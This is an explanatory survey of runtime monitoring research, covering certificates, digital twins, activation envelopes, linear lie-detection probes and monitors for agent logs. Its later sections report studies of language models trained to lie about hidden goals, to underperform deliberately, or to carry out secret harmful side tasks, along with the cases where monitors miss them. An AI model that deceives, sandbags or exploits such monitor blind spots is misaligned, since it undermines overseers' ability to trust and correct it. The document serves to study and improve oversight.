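*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds a state machine from the steps an agent takes, without hidden states. In a *directly-follows* machine, each step links to every step that came immediately after it in some recorded run. The method needs only positive examples (sequences the machine should accept) and builds a machine in milliseconds. The paper uses these machines to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop runs early. It concludes that language-model agents "admit compact structural abstractions" despite their apparent complexity.

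These abstractions describe only the order of an agent's steps. Suppose the retailer's agent handles small refunds by looking up the purchase, reading the policy and issuing the refund. For large refunds, it asks a supervisor for approval after reading the policy. If the recorded runs include both kinds, the machine has a link from reading the policy to issuing the refund. It therefore accepts a large refund without approval, unless the engineer records large and small refunds as different steps. It also can't detect a stale index, because that doesn't change the order of the steps.

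The learned model may also reject healthy runs, because an agent can solve a task in a way that nobody has recorded. A proof would require the model to include every real run. Counting or linking recorded steps cannot ensure this, so engineers have to measure the monitor's accuracy on new runs.

### Comparing a system with its digital twin

*A Model-Based Approach for Monitoring and Diagnosing Digital Twin Discrepancies* (Hosseinkhani, Leucker and colleagues, 2024) describes how to detect that a digital twin has drifted from the real system it simulates, and how to work out which part might be responsible.

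One example is a tent with three heating zones, three heaters and four temperature sensors, A to D. Each zone's controller simulates how the heat will spread and switches the heater on if it predicts a temperature below 20 °C. A monitor on each sensor raises an alarm if the temperature is below 19.5 °C and has not risen by at least 5% in the past 42 seconds. The digital twin should never behave like this, so an alarm means the tent and the twin have diverged.

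A solver then looks for the smallest sets of faulty parts that would explain the alarms. It applies the rule that any working part whose inputs are all correct produces a correct output. This rule doesn't depend on what happens inside the part, so the twin can include neural networks or complicated simulations, as long as the engineer knows how the parts are connected.

This rule alone wasn't enough for the tent. The heaters affect the sensors, and the sensors affect the heaters through the controllers, so a fault anywhere in this loop could explain any alarm. Adding time to the model solved this. A heater that switches on now changes the temperature only at the next time step, so the solver can separate causes from later effects.

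The method was tested with sensor B stuck at 25 °C. Two of the controllers average B's reading with that of a neighbouring sensor, so they calculate 20 °C even if the neighbour reads only 15 °C. The monitors on sensors A and C raised alarms. The solver's possible explanations included a fault in B alone, faults in both A and C, and faults in both A and heater 3. An engineer who thinks one fault is more likely than two would check B first and find the problem, but the alarms don't rule out the other explanations. This was one example, and the "real" tent was also a simulation, so it doesn't show how often the method would identify the faulty part in practice.

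### Why a gap doesn't show which side is wrong

If the twin predicts 21 °C and a sensor reads 18 °C, a heater may have failed, the sensor may be wrong, or its message may have arrived late. The tent may also be working properly in a colder wind than the simulation assumes. A run with a broken heater and an accurate simulation can form a critical pair with a run with a working heater and an inaccurate simulation, because both can produce the same 3 °C gap. To tell them apart, the engineer needs another source of information, such as the heater's power consumption or a separate thermometer.

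Automatically correcting the simulation can hide a fault. In another experiment, Hosseinkhani and colleagues let the controller adjust the simulation's constants whenever the gap between prediction and measurement became too large. This helps if the simulation was inaccurate, but if a heater is slowly losing power, the constants may be adjusted to match the weakened heater. The gap then closes and the alarm stops, although the heater still needs repair. Engineers could reduce this risk by allowing only constants that a healthy tent could have and raising an alarm if none of them fit the measurements.

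### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can also prove that a system is safe under an approximate model, then monitor whether the real system still meets the proof's assumptions. Such proofs often use certificates. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state and limits how that number can change, on average, from one step to the next, which proves a property of whole runs. A *barrier certificate* is a supermartingale certificate for proving safety. Its number is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average.

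If a barrier certificate starts at a value of 0.05, Ville's inequality implies that the system's chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 5%.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step it has a 75% chance of moving 0.01 closer and a 25% chance of slipping back by the same amount, so on average it gets 0.005 closer per step. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, and an average fall of at least 0.005 per step proves that the robot will eventually arrive. A slope missing from the model could make slips more common and break this condition.

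The monitor tests the condition by betting on slips. For example, it could multiply its money by 1.3 after each slip and by 0.9 after each forward step. If the slip probability is 25%, the bet is fair, because 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1. If the monitor starts with $1 and raises an alarm at $20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. The alarm takes about 40 steps on average if the slip probability is a constant 50%, and about 600 if it is a constant 30%.

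A robot that slips 30% of the time still moves 0.004 closer to its target per step on average, so it will reach the target even though the certificate's condition is false. Under the theorem, an alarm in this case is correct, because a false alarm is defined as one raised while the condition still holds. An operator who cares only about whether the robot arrives might call it a false alarm.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to barrier certificates that were learned from data and may be wrong from the start. Kurečka and colleagues test the model itself, using a monitor that bets against the model's intervals and can detect that a learned interval excludes the true probability.

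### Why only false alarms have a firm limit

The table compares what the researchers prove about each monitor. Here α is the false-alarm limit that the designer chooses, such as 5%.

| Monitor | Condition it tests | Proven limit on false alarms | What is proven about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurečka and colleagues | Each next step has probabilities that the model allows | α over a run of any length | For very small α, it is about as fast as the best fixed rule of the same type, if that rule steadily gains evidence |
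| Giacobbe and colleagues | The certificate's average change stays within its limit | α over a run of any length | An alarm is likely if the condition fails by enough for long enough |
| Cao and colleagues | The barrier's value does not rise on average | α per episode | No general guarantee |

The false-alarm limits require only fair bets, and the designer can work out from the condition which bets are fair. Detection depends on what has gone wrong, which the designer doesn't know in advance. A bet on slips gains nothing if the robot's problem is a failing battery that hasn't affected its movement yet.

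No monitor can guarantee to detect every change quickly. If its chance of a false alarm is at most α, its chance of detecting a fault within *n* observations is at most α plus the total variation distance between the distributions of healthy and faulty logs of that length. For the retailer's search tool, the distance was 0.36 after ten searches. A monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms can therefore detect the failing disk within ten searches at most 41% of the time. As the effect of a fault gets smaller, this maximum falls towards 5%.

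Detection theorems therefore need an assumption about the size of the fault. Giacobbe and colleagues turn each change in the certificate into a score that averages zero or less when the condition holds. Suppose the average score is instead at least ε at every step, no score exceeds 1, and the monitor always stakes a fraction ε/2 of its money. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor then has at least a 95% chance of raising an alarm within

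(8 / ε²) × ln 400

steps, if all of its money is on this strategy at the start. For the robot with a 50% slip probability, ε is 0.25 and the guarantee takes effect after about 770 steps. For a 30% slip probability, ε is 0.05 and it takes about 19,000 steps. The simple bet on slips was much faster on average in both cases. The theorem also requires a stake that matches ε, which the designer wouldn't normally know. Experiments are therefore more informative about how quickly a practical monitor would detect a fault.

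### How often the monitors noticed

Giacobbe and colleagues disturbed three simulated control systems so that their certificates no longer held in some or all states. They compared a monitor that weighted all its stored evidence equally with one that gave more weight to evidence from states near the current state. The table shows how many of 50 runs each monitor detected, with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

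| Disturbance | Observations at which the condition failed | Detected with equal weights | Detected with more weight on nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 34 |
| Controller with 5% weaker feedback | 100% | 19 | 16 |
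| Controller with 20% weaker feedback | 100% | 50 | 50 |

In the building and the tanks, the condition failed in some regions but held on average over the whole run, so the monitor with equal weights found no overall problem. The other monitor could learn where the certificate did badly and bet only there, but it still took a median of 3,043 observations to detect the 8% heating loss. With 5% weaker feedback, the condition failed at every step, but the effect was too small relative to random variation for either monitor to detect it in most runs. On a further set of neural-network certificates, giving more weight to nearby states raised the share of disturbed runs that triggered an alarm from about 11% to 43%.

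A monitor can also miss a large change if it summarises its observations badly. Kurečka and colleagues describe an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells. The model predicts that each move succeeds 75% of the time, but a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right actually succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. If the agent chooses each direction equally often, the overall success rate is still 75%, so a monitor that records only how well the outcomes match the predicted probabilities will never detect the wind.

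A monitor that learns separately about every move in every cell can detect the wind, but slowly. When the agent tried to move left 90% of the time, it needed about 2,100 steps on average. A monitor that also used the agent's position to combine evidence from different cells needed about 350, and a monitor that knew the wind's strength in advance needed about 130.

The same researchers tested their monitors on 925 combinations of system, error and model. In all 148 cases where the model was correct, false alarms stayed below the 5% limit. To measure detection, they used 210,221 runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. Their own monitor missed 5.0% of them. The monitor based on how well outcomes matched predictions missed 15.8%, and the one that learned about every move separately missed 21.5%. All three had the same false-alarm guarantee, so an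 operator can't use it to choose between them.

### Stopping a robot arm

Cao and colleagues first tried their monitor on simulated systems. When the barrier certificate was valid, the false-alarm rate from the worst starting state was 0.9%, against a limit of 5%. In another test, they added a disturbance that made a valid certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe.

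They also tested it on π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements). The robot arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

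The designer can set a threshold that stays constant, starts high and falls, or starts low and rises. The table shows how this choice affected 180 runs with faults. The limits in the second column apply when the barrier certificate is valid.

| Alarm threshold | Proven limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 |
| Starts high and falls | 10% | 65 |
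| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Starts low and rises | 27% | 19 |

Cao and colleagues chose the rising threshold for their main test because a missed exit is serious on a robot. It prevented the most exits but gave up the usual 10% limit on false alarms. No fault-free run raised an alarm, so the false-alarm rate may be much lower than 27%. The limit applies to each run separately, because the monitor restarts with $1 each time. A robot that performs thousands of tasks could still have many false alarms unless the designer divides the permitted 10% among them, which would make each fault harder to detect.

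Stopping the robot made it safer but didn't help it finish its tasks. It completed 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the monitor and 10 with it. The researchers then used the recorded runs to correct the robot's movements, after which it completed 101 runs and left the workspace in only one. They tested this correction from the same starting positions, so the result doesn't show how well it would work for other faults.

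In one run with the wine bottle, the monitor's alarm at step 154 stopped the arm, which would otherwise have left the workspace at step 206. Most of the exits the monitor missed happened much faster. When a strong force pushed the hand during the drawer task, or a large rotation affected the bowl task, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

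## Do a neural network's internal signals reveal failures that its outputs hide?

When a neural network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called an *activation*. Reading activations as well as inputs and outputs gives a monitor more observations, which can remove critical pairs (a faulty run and a healthy run that look identical to the monitor) but never add them. Engineers choosing sensors for a spacecraft can check whether any pairs remain by running a solver on a compact model of the spacecraft. For a network without such a model, researchers have to collect healthy and failed runs and measure how well the activations separate them.

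*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) describes two language models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure. Researchers trained one model to pursue that goal, so its denial is a lie, while the other model's denial is true. The text alone doesn't show which model is lying, but a classifier using the models' activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

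Other critical pairs remain. For example, a monitor can't detect the retailer's stale index from activations alone, because the language model does the same calculation whether or not "30 days" is still correct.

The rule about extra observations also assumes an ideal monitor. Giving more activations to a monitor that learns from examples can make it worse if it picks up patterns that hold only in those examples.

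### Recording what healthy activations look like

An *envelope monitor* stores a summary of the activations that a network produces on healthy data, and raises an alarm when a new input produces activations outside it. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build one for an image classifier in five steps:

1. Choose a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of an image.
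2. Run the trained network on its training images again. For each image it classifies correctly, write 1 for every neuron in the layer with a positive activation and 0 for the others.
3. Store a separate set of these patterns for each class, such as "stop sign".
4. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. If the stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, this adds 101, 011 and 000.
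5. During operation, raise an alarm if a new image's pattern is not in the set for the class that the network predicts.

The table shows the results for a network that classifies handwritten digits and misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column gives the share of misclassified images that raised an alarm.

| γ | Images that raised an alarm | Share of alarms that were real errors | Share of errors caught |
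|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

A larger envelope makes alarms rarer and more often right, but the monitor then misses most errors. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the guarantee that every alarm means the network produced a pattern outside the stored set. The network's answer can still be right, and even with γ = 2 about two-thirds of the alarms were on correctly classified images.

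Patterns of ones and zeros don't show how strongly each neuron responds. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records each neuron's lowest and highest activation across the training inputs of a class. In the paper's example, the monitored layer has two neurons, and four training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). These define a box in which the first activation lies between 0.30 and 0.52 and the second between 0.45 and 0.51. If the network assigns a new input to this class with activations of (0.20, 0.48), the monitor raises an alarm because 0.20 is below 0.30.

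A single box can include a lot of empty space if the training inputs fall into separate groups. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group similar activations first and draw a box around each group. They prove that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it, and that it raises no false alarms once no further healthy input would enlarge the boxes. Neither result limits how many faults the monitor misses, because an unfamiliar input can produce activations inside a box.

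The original box monitor checks one layer and gives a yes-or-no result. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks several layers and counts how many values fall outside their ranges. The operator can choose a threshold for this count that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

### An envelope with room for small changes

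*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) tested envelope monitors on a laboratory race track. Training images never cover every small variation, so slight changes in daylight could make a monitor flag ordinary images as new. A false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high for a self-driving car.

Cheng's solution uses a technique from the verification of small networks. For each training image, a program calculates a range for every monitored neuron that covers the neuron's values for all images within a distance Δ of the original. The envelope must include these whole ranges, so no input within Δ of a training image can raise an alarm.

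In a preliminary test, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms but raised few warnings of any kind. The proof limits only false alarms, as with the monitors that bet against a certificate.

Envelope monitors don't need examples of failure, so they can react to faults that nobody foresaw. But they detect unusual activations rather than wrong answers, so they can miss a lie that a language model tells in response to an ordinary question.

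### Training a probe

A *linear probe* learns from examples of both healthy and failed behaviour. It reads the activations at one layer while the model processes one token, and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w contains one weight per activation, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for failed examples and close to 0 for healthy ones. It does not change the language model.

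Suppose a probe reads two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −0.5. If the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p is about 0.88. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is −1 and p is about 0.27. A real probe reads thousands of activations, but it still needs far less computation than the language model itself.

To train a probe for lies, researchers typically instruct a model to be honest in some conversations and to deceive in others, and record its activations. They then use ordinary conversations to set the alarm threshold, for example so that 1% of them raise a false alarm. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many "deception" probes are in effect trained to detect lies, although a person can also deceive with a true statement.

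Some companies already use probes in production. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention a system by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) that combines activations from several layers and scores text as it streams. It defends against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

### Detection rates when false alarms must be rare

Researchers often report a probe's *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed example a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many failures, because an operator who can tolerate few false alarms has to set a high threshold.

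*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification in agents' runs. But at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If turns are independent, flagging 2% of them gives a healthy run of 20 turns about a one in three chance of a false alarm.

Google's Gemini generated the runs, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the recorded text. The probe's signal therefore came from the text of the runs and not from Gemini's internal state.

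Small mistakes in setting a probe's threshold can also change its measured detection rate. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

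### Lies unlike those in the training data

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether probes trained on prompted lies also detect lies that models learn through training. For the prompted lies, they told 31 open models to answer trivia questions falsely, with motives that included pressure and role-play. Detection was generally better in more capable models.

They also trained 13 *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. One assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another fabricates academic citations and denies doing so. The next table compares three detectors on the two kinds of lie. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted, so 0.5 is chance.

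| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC stayed at 0.75, so it still detected some of the signal. Its threshold had been set on ordinary conversations and was wrong for this data.

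The training data probably explains many such failures. If every training example is honest, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, so a probe may learn to recognise either. When the model lies, a probe that learned to recognise the model's answer will rate the lie as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Natarajan and colleagues in which average AUROC outside the training domain was about 0.37, worse than chance. In its own tests with randomised answer codes, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely.

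*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Google's Gemma 3 models. Training the probes on examples in varied styles raised their average AUROC on unfamiliar styles to about 0.98, though a new writing style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues extended this approach with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and larger probes, including a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They tested these probes on eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately does badly at maths.

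A much simpler signal worked about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The next-word probabilities revealed most of the lies without a probe, even though the visible replies did not.

The probes also performed well on false answers that no researcher had trained into the models. These came from models developed in China, which often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model tested, every type of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers left out answers that a judge model rated as partly truthful, so this test covered only the clearest cases.

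### How can researchers know that a model is lying?

All these figures depend on labels for which replies are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They are mainly concerned with *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a reply as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

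A model may give a false reply without intending to deceive, just as a stick insect deceives predators without intending to. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply be responding to the name. Researchers can test for this by varying the situation to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other person believes, but each example takes careful work.

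The model may also be playing a role rather than trying to deceive anyone. In one test from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent and invites it to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its rigid posture and adrenaline, like a character in a novel. MASK's method would still label the reply as dishonest.

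Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different language model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They conclude that Gemini's statement "I am Qwen" may be better described as a mistaken belief than as a lie. They say a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether probes trained on simple lies will detect strategic deception without reliable examples of it. They don't claim that the probes will fail. They add that even perfect labels might not be enough. A model could in theory be a giant table with a stored reply for every input. Some replies might be deceptive, but the table would look them up in the same way as honest ones, so a probe would have no internal difference to detect.

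### Ways round the labelling problem

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, which lets them avoid the question of intent. Their training data consists of cases where the transcript is enough to determine the label. For example, a tool might report that three tests failed, after which the model says that all of them passed. The researchers estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong.

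Smith and colleagues considered this approach and found that it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger might represent the answer as false internally, which would make the output a knowing falsehood, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Cooney and colleagues check a model's behaviour on other tasks for signs of a belief it denies. They asked the model that denies knowing the user's gender to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender, and it used the feminine form. On unfamiliar tasks of this kind, the stronger of their two base models acted on the belief it had been given in 78% of cases. But the method is partly circular, because showing that a model has a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can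 therefore only build test cases whose lies some method can detect.

On the maths organism, the probe and the label disagreed. The probe did not flag the model's denials that it was underperforming, an apparent missed fault. After further tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal of underperforming. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers who revise a label after seeing the probe's result need independent evidence for the revision.

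Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply, which provides another source of labels and text that a monitor can read directly. A judge model that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on lies that Cooney and colleagues had trained models to tell. The selection of examples helped the judge, because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. Smith and colleagues warn that labels taken from written reasoning count a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down, so they can't show whether a probe would catch such cases. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases in 2026 where training had accidentally put pressure on models' written reasoning, which can make it a less reliable signal.

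Researchers can also label actions instead of beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secretly instructed them to do a harmful side task. A judge model marked the steps that served the side task. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They used the difference between the two scores as the alarm signal.

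On 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark with hidden side tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. After the side task began, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the agent's steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large language model.

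The researchers set each threshold using the healthy steps in the test itself, whereas an operator would have to choose it in advance. The text monitors also had no access to the agents' written reasoning. The agents had been told to carry out the side task, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would detect an agent that began one without instructions.

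## How well do monitors separate failed from healthy runs of AI agents?

Activation probes need access to a model's internal state, which an operator who rents a model from another company usually lacks. Most monitors for agents instead read the log of a run, which contains its messages, tool calls, results and timings. In 2026, several research groups tested monitors on agent and robot runs with known outcomes. They measured the share of failed runs and the share of healthy runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. To interpret these two rates, an operator also has to know how often the agent fails.

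### When failures are rare

Suppose an agent fails in one run out of 1,000. Its monitor raises an alarm on 90% of failed runs and on 5% of healthy ones. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs fail, and 90 of them raise an alarm.
- 99,900 runs are healthy, and 4,995 of them raise an alarm.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, or 1.8%. Staff would have to check about 56 alarms to find one failure. If r is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

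r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Catching every failure would raise the share of true alarms to only 2.0%, because nearly all alarms come from healthy runs. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

A far larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be true on a benchmark, where agents fail often. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used runs from τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, in which agents failed about 34% of the time. At that failure rate, 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be true.

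### Naming an injected fault

Researchers can get failed runs with reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agentic Executions Fail* for AgentChaosBench, a test set built from five applications, including one that drafts books and one that turns questions into database queries. In each application, three to five agents pass work to one another and call tools. All the agents use the same small language model.

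The researchers gave every application five tasks. They ran each task once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 runs. In some runs a tool returned an error, took 15 seconds longer than usual or gave an altered result. In others a request went to the wrong agent, or a safety check approved a request regardless of its content. The researchers removed every sign that a fault had been injected from the logs, and then asked five language models to rank the possible explanations, including "no fault", and to name the component responsible.

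| Model reading the log | Right fault ranked first | Right component ranked first | Both right | Healthy runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 23% | 8% | 1 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 20% | 9% | 14 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.2% | 27% | 16% | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 27% | 15% | 24 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.8% | 31% | 22% | 22 of 25 |

Random guessing would name the right fault about 9% of the time. Qwen3-14B did well on healthy runs, but a program that always answered "no fault" would classify all 25 of them correctly.

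The models easily found faults that left an error message. When a tool had failed outright, Qwen3-14B had the right fault among its top three answers in all 25 runs. The right fault was in its top three in only six of the 25 runs where an agent repeated the same tool call, and in one of the 25 where the safety check gave a forced approval.

These last two faults are hard to detect for different reasons. The log showed how many times each identical call occurred, but the models failed to use this evidence of a loop. A short script could count the repeats, although it would have to ignore harmless ones, such as the 1,591 identical checks of an internal message queue in one log. A forced approval looks exactly like a genuine one in the log, so a monitor can tell them apart only with information about which requests the safety check should refuse.

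### Adding a healthy run for comparison

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a reference run, the log of the same task without a fault. Qwen3-14B then had the right fault among its top three answers 10.7 percentage points more often. Most of the improvement came from a few faults, including a tool returning far too much text (a gain of 55 points) and a tool being slow (35 points). Recognising these faults requires knowing the normal length or duration, which the reference run provides.

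The reference run did not help with forced approvals, because the safety check had also approved the request in the healthy run. For altered tool results, the models did 5 to 15 points worse. The altered text was plausible, and the comparison gave them no consistent sign that it was wrong.

These comparisons were easier than the ones most operators would face. The researchers made the agents' language model always choose the most likely token, so that differences between the two runs would come from the fault. Two healthy runs of a deployed agent can differ simply because the model samples its replies at random, and a monitor would have to separate those differences from the effects of a fault.

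The diagnoses were also unstable. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again on the same logs, its first answer changed in 48% of cases, though overall accuracy moved by less than a point. An operator investigating an alarm could therefore get a different explanation on a second try.

### Alarms that ignore the fault

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested monitors on an unfinished agent system that checks accounting documents. They created documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of these, they made both a clean set and a set with one error, such as a total that didn't match the individual amounts. The other 20 had only a clean set, which made 220 runs in total.

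The system had two known defects. It read every document, including bank statements and shipping records, as if it were an invoice. The component that should have compared documents with one another received no other documents.

One monitor looked for extracted values that had no basis in the document. It fired on every run and reported an average of 45.7 problems, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. Two other monitors compared each run with the rest, looking for incomplete extraction or unusual timing. On 41% of runs, at least one of these two fired. The researchers had expected the runs with errors to stand out, but found no difference in how the monitors fired on clean and faulty runs.

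An alarm that is equally likely with and without a fault provides no evidence about the fault. Suppose one run in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor fires on 41% of faulty and healthy runs alike. Only one alarm in 1,000 would be true, so staff would find as many faults by checking the same number of runs at random. A monitor that fires on every run detects 100% of faults, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

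The same alarms were good evidence of a different fault, a defect in the invoice template. The template caused the 45.7 problems per run, producing nearly the same errors whatever the documents contained. Boston and colleagues argue that engineers should repair such defects first because they hide smaller errors. A defect that affected only long documents would hide less, since a monitor could still detect errors in the short ones.

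The researchers also sorted the 10,453 findings by severity and sent 243 of them to a person. This 43-fold reduction saved staff time but did not show that staff received the right cases. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from a monitor that reported missing documents on every run, because the simulator had counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system and the monitor therefore checked for 20 documents instead of 10. The other 23 came from the comparisons between runs, which had not distinguished clean documents from faulty ones.

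### Warning before a run ends

PrefixGuard tries to predict a failure while the agent is still working. After each step, it does the following:

1. It converts the step into a record of the agent's action, the tool, its arguments and the result, then turns the words in the record into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network estimates which of 16 learned event types the step belongs to (32 on one benchmark).
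3. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, updates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps.
4. If the risk passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Huang and colleagues trained these networks on completed runs, using only each run's final result to label its steps. With a three-step lookahead, the last four steps of every failed run count as risky, and all other steps count as safe.

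This saves people from labelling each step, but it can mark a step as safe after the agent has made the decisive mistake. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 83 failed runs of an agent that handled banking requests. In 78 of them, the agent got a required step wrong or left it out. The first such mistake came a median of four required steps before the failure showed, and in one case 26 steps before. A monitor with a short horizon may therefore learn to recognise the end of a failed run rather than the mistake.

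Huang and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that they had kept out of training, 718 of them on τ²-Bench. They took the highest risk score from each run and placed the threshold just above the 648th lowest of these scores, which left 70 runs above it. If the next healthy run comes from the same mix of runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 719 places in the ranking, so its chance of a false alarm is at most 71/719, or 9.9%.

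The method was tested on four benchmarks with a target of at most 10% false alarms. The table compares the shortest horizon with an unlimited one. The last column shows how much of a failed run remained, on average, when the alarm came, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | False alarms | Failures caught | Share of run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
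| WebArena | unlimited | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench | unlimited | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (varied skills) | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | unlimited | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
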